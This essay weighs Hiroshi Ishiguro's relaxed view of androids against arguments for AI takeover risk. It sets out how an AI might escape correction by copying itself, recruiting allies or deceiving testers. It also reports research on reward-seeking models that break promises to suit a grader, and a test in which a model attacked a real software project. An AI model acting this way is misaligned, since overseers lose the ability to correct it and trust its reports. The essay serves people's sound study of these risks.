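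This puts the burden of proof on Gabriel, but perhaps holds him to the wrong standard. In law and ethics, "human" refers to those who have certain rights and a certain dignity. A society can use the word this way without a scientific definition, just as it can set an age of adulthood that biology doesn't determine. Ishiguro's later view, that androids become human through recognition, is close to this. If society decides who counts as human, he and Gabriel disagree about what it should decide, and experiments can't settle that disagreement.

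Ishiguro does take a moral view of the blurring. He told Jiang and Cheng that it is a good thing, and that people who accept robots as human will give them proportionate rights, or at least treat them with care and not destroy them. A defender of Gabriel could answer that if society can grant a status to machines, it can also withdraw that status from people. The quoted lines are too short to tell whether Gabriel would make this argument himself.

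In *Nautilus*, Fotini Markopoulou accepted that humans shape their world with tools but objected that this does not always enhance them: "We could be cutting off parts." She compared technologies to spotlights, which brighten one part of reality and may leave another unseen. Ishiguro replied, "That is evolution," and she moved on to another subject.

Ishiguro is right that evolution can take abilities away. Some cave fish, for example, have lost their eyes. But elsewhere he uses "evolution" for gains, such as vaccines and artificial limbs. If the word covers losses as well, calling robots part of human evolution doesn't show whether they will be good for humans.

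The bioethicist Yuriko Ryan connects this worry to AI takeover in *Between Ishiguros*, a Hastings Center essay about the Expo pavilion. She asks which human capacities will diminish as AI and robotics amplify others, and fears that people who lost the habit of critical thinking might be "ruled by humanoid replicas of ourselves". She imagines an android reviewing someone's medical records and advising that person to consent to die. The example is speculative, and she offers no evidence that events are heading that way. But the loss she describes matters more than most, because people who could no longer judge a machine's advice would have trouble noticing when it was bad.

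Ryan also quotes Ishiguro as saying that people today have a responsibility to "create and design our own future". This would have been a better reply to Markopoulou, because biological evolution has no designer, while people who design their future can try to keep the abilities they value.

### What natural selection might favour

Evolution also offers little reassurance. Most species that ever lived are extinct. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago even though they made stone tools and used fire, although many people today carry some of their genes. Whether it would be a catastrophe for machines to replace biological humans in a similar way is a moral question that can't be settled by looking at evolution.

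Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, also started from evolution but reached the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread, but not genes. AI systems can meet these conditions, since developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well.

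Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to hand more and more work to whichever AI systems give them an advantage, and to supervise those systems less because supervision is slow. Over many rounds of competition, and without anyone intending it, the systems that spread may be those best at gaining influence and avoiding replacement, if necessary by deceiving people.

Ishiguro and Hendrycks disagree mainly about what is evolving. Ishiguro sees humans as evolving through technology, while Hendrycks treats AI systems as the evolving population and people as part of their environment.

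Ishiguro's interview with Jiang and Cheng contains a possible reply to Hendrycks. Speaking of future robots, he said that "if they were detrimental to us, we wouldn't use them". On this view, people select robots as breeders select dogs, and most dogs have turned out friendly. The point is a serious one, because developers do choose which systems to keep and can test them beforehand. Hendrycks would answer that competition limits this choice, since a company that holds back a risky but profitable system may lose to one that doesn't. Testing a system may also be less reliable than watching whether a dog bites, because a system that had learned to deceive its testers might pass every test.

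Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Ishiguro's more relaxed view depends on people noticing that a system is harmful and giving it up while they still can.

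## Whether the risk is controllable

Ishiguro told AFP in 2019 that "the risk is controllable", but he didn't explain who would control it or how. Readers have to look to his other interviews for those details. A controllable risk can still cause harm if nobody is there to control it or has the means to.

### Users and society as the safeguard

In the same story, which Rappler carried, Ishiguro said that humans and robots do not differ. That alone is little comfort, because humans have always been dangerous to one another, and he thinks they are more likely than robots to run out of control. If robots became like us, we should expect some of them to be ambitious or dishonest.

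In his written answers to Jiang and colleagues, Ishiguro said that the "new species" of robots would live in harmony with people, who wouldn't use robots that were detrimental to them. In a later conversation that MoN Takanawa published, he said that androids become human only when society wants and recognises them. Harmony is a prediction, but the other two remarks imply a safeguard, in that users reject harmful machines and society decides which ones to accept.

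People do reject harmful products, though often slowly. Scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The companies that made it resisted, but petrol cannot act to keep itself in use.

Some of Ishiguro's own remarks make this safeguard look weaker. In the Barbican catalogue, he said future autonomous systems will be "beyond the understanding of most people". Users can reject a machine they don't understand if it visibly hurts someone, but they might easily miss a subtler harm. People are also less careful with machines than with each other, if Ishiguro is right about the audiences of a play in which an android recites poems to a dying girl. He told Nautilus that they found it natural to accept the robot's message and would have doubted a human more.

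Recognition could also make robots harder to control. Ishiguro expects people to give the robots they accept at least a right not to be destroyed, and he told the Goethe-Institut that robots able to interact with humans should have rights, just as freed slaves and animals gained them. Societies restrain dangerous people who have rights, so they could presumably restrain androids too. But they would need stronger grounds to destroy an android than to discard a faulty appliance.

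### How a takeover could happen

The main argument for expecting an AI takeover has three steps:

1. Training can give an AI system goals that nobody intended.
2. Very different goals make the same means useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
3. A system that pursued those means and was capable enough could escape correction.

Unintended goals can arise because developers don't write a modern AI system's goals line by line. They reward the system for good results, and it may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with those results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. "The AIs have goals that we did not put in," the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said on a World Economic Forum podcast. He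 compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub without knowing what kind of adult it will be.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that different goals favour the same means. Yamakawa's chess machine, which protects itself because it can't win when it is off, is one example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, according to *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks. The claim is about what would be useful to a system that plans ahead, but not every system would act on it. A program that makes no long-term plans, or that has learned to accept correction, might never resist shutdown.

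An AI system would need considerable ability to escape correction. It might behave well until people depended on it, or copy itself to other computers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that such a system could also recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. That confusion would make it difficult for society to reach a judgement about the machine, as Ishiguro's safeguard requires.

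The argument that an AI could escape human control does not require the AI to be hateful, conscious or a separate species, so Ishiguro's view that humans and robots do not differ in kind does not answer it. People could prevent an escape by refusing to use harmful robots, but only if they noticed the harm while they could still switch the system off. In these interviews he does not discuss whether many goals would give an AI reason to avoid shutdown. His best answer, that engineers should design a robot's desires with care, addresses the problem of unintended goals.

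### Robots with desires

Ishiguro compares robots with artificial limbs, which have no aims of their own. An artificial hand closes around a cup when the wearer wants it to.

In 2019, Ishiguro told AFP that his laboratory was "focusing on intention and desire," which it was trying to give its robots. *Development of an Autonomous Android with Conversational Capability* (Ishiguro, Minato and Koyama, 2019) describes an android based on both. The funding agency JST's official page for a project he directed lists communication based on a model of "desire, intention, and behavior" among the project's aims. He had given Traxler the reason in 2018, saying that a robot simply carries out people's orders, but one with desires could have much more authentic conversations.

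"Desire" here means something modest, such as wanting to keep a chat going for ten minutes, which is no threat to humanity. *A study of interactive robot architecture*, a 2022 paper by Minato, Sakai, Ishiguro and colleagues, takes seven desires from research on everyday conversation, including the desires for knowledge, empathy and approval. The android's internal state changes with its desires and with what the other person does, and the software then picks a suitable topic.

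Ishiguro also said in the Barbican catalogue that these intentions and desires were "not a learning function" but "just a complicated computer program". This helps with safety, because engineers can read and change desires they have written into a program, so they have much less reason to worry about goals they never intended. If he had this kind of robot in mind in 2019, his assurance was reasonable.

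That argument is less convincing for his latest Geminoid, which runs on a large language model. The model's developers shaped it through training, and nobody can simply look up its goals. Ishiguro told *Nautilus* that his next big proposal is about "how to form the ego", which he described as a collection of personalities.

In his 2025 Barcelona lecture, Ishiguro warned that people who design the desires of autonomous robots must make sure "they are not harmful", according to the "la Caixa" Foundation. He wanted philosophers and cognitive scientists to join the discussion. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a similar problem the core of AI alignment. But Ishiguro offers no way to check whether a trained system has the desires its designers wanted.

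Ishiguro said in the Barbican catalogue that societies of humans and machines will need new social norms to stay stable. Japan's education ministry described a research project with a similar aim, to study how robots with intentions and desires affect society and then propose norms for living with them (MEXT, 2020). Norms could limit what companies sell and what users ask for, but they would restrain the robot itself only if it already had some reason to follow them.

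Avatars raise these worries much less because a person operates them and they serve that person's aims. When the operator stops, so does the avatar. Someone could use one for fraud, but that would be human misuse, not an AI takeover. However, Ishiguro told Jiang and Cheng that avatars would gain autonomous functions and work even without remote control. An avatar that worked alone all day would effectively be an autonomous robot.

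### The evidence from 2026

Users can reject a harmful system only if its behaviour shows that it is harmful. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a kind of model whose behaviour might not show this. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it does what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims.

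To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty; in the other, the two were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in training broke the promise.

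| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't measure how often a finished product would break a promise. The researchers expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove, however, because a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences gets high scores, and training has nothing to penalise. They also say a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their test doesn't distinguish between these motives, so it isn't evidence that o3 was trying to preserve itself.

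A second case involved real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026. In the technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by attacking a real software project, and created an account to win over the project's maintainer. Those attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

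Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. But people will also give AI systems impossible tasks by mistake outside laboratories.

In October, AISI returned to the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The technical paper had left unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. A model that mistakes real people for part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In a lecture that Gibbs reported, Christiano said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

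Ishiguro could fairly point out that people stayed in control throughout. They noticed the activity within days, and nothing came of it. But a security team watching its own network caught the problem, and ordinary users don't have a security team, so the incident is better evidence for control by specialists than by the public. It is also little evidence of whether people could control systems capable enough to hide what they are doing.

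Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, is far less confident than Ishiguro. In Toronto in November he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that a person would have no more success stopping them than stopping the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton said at the same event that people do not know how to keep superintelligence under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

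Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. He knows the subject well, having helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Yet he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, which would make little sense if he thought control impossible. He and Ishiguro could both call the risk controllable, but Ishiguro concludes that people needn't be afraid, while Christiano thinks people are not yet doing what control requires.

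### The dangers Ishiguro names

In his Goethe-Institut profile, Ishiguro said his "worst AI nightmare" was using AI to predict the future. He said AI makes predictions from present data and cannot take into account that humans evolve. For example, he said an AI system that conducted job interviews would hire few black people because it would judge them by data from a society that has discriminated against them.

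This is an example of a harm that users might not reject. The employer using the system may be happy with it, while the rejected applicants never chose it and may not find out why they failed. Society could still step in through anti-discrimination law, but someone would first have to discover the pattern in the rejections.

He also thinks it would be dangerous if people all over the world listened to the same songs, but he told Kitagawa that AI will make people more diverse, with more values and more ways for music to spread. However, the average song he thinks AI can write for many people would be a step towards sameness. AI could have either effect, depending on whether people use it to make something of their own or let it choose for them.

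### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a risk that is much closer to Ishiguro's picture of people merging with technology than a robot revolt is. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will depend on people less and have less reason to respond to what people want.

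Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company might replace some staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Those that refuse may fall behind. Changes in one area also affect the others, since people with less economic power may find it harder to influence politics. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even though no AI system planned to seize power.

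This is a serious problem for Ishiguro's safeguard because users judge one product at a time. They could accept each product because it is helpful and still end up with much less influence than they wanted.

Ishiguro might reply that the question wrongly treats humans and technology as rivals. He told Kitagawa that smartphones and humans are "already one and the same". But someone can depend on a device without controlling it. A phone's maker can change its software overnight, and a person who had merged with a machine might depend for memory or judgement on a company that could do the same.

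His avatar work is a better reply. He wants avatars to let older people, people with disabilities and carers work from home, which would keep more people in the economy. This would help as long as employers needed human operators, but they would no longer need them if the avatars later worked just as well on their own.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possibility, and the claim that people could never recover is the hardest part to establish. Voters can pass laws as long as they have political power, and people who own shares in AI companies could benefit even without jobs. Ishiguro's safeguard would be stronger if society used such powers to decide how much to hand over to AI, instead of leaving that to millions of separate purchases.

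### Would machine bodies be an existential catastrophe?

Ishiguro expects people eventually to replace their protein bodies with longer-lasting ones. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development.

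Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that began on Earth, not only *Homo sapiens*. If people with machine bodies carried on a good civilisation, the end of biological humanity would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. It could reduce the risk of one, because, as Ishiguro says, people with bodies fit for space could survive the destruction of the Earth.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with a highly advanced economy and technology in which nobody was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If conscious experience matters most, a world of androids that felt nothing would be a catastrophe, however advanced it was. Someone who valued only knowledge or achievement might disagree.

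Ishiguro's test of social recognition couldn't rule this out. He told Traxler that nobody can establish consciousness objectively. Traxler believed Ishiguro was conscious, but admitted that she would probably change her mind if he opened his body and she saw mechanical parts. People might make the opposite mistake and believe that a convincing android was conscious when it wasn't. A society that had welcomed millions of androids could still be wrong about whether any of them felt anything.

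The machines might also hold only copies of people, in which case everyone who had tried to move into a machine would be dead. This might still not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, provided that the copies were conscious and flourished, because his definition is about the future of intelligent life, which can survive an event that is terrible for everyone alive.

Forcing people into machine bodies would be gravely wrong even if their descendants were glad of it. But if people could refuse and still have a say in society, some would probably stay biological for a long time. They could notice if the change was going badly, and humanity could still return to biological life.
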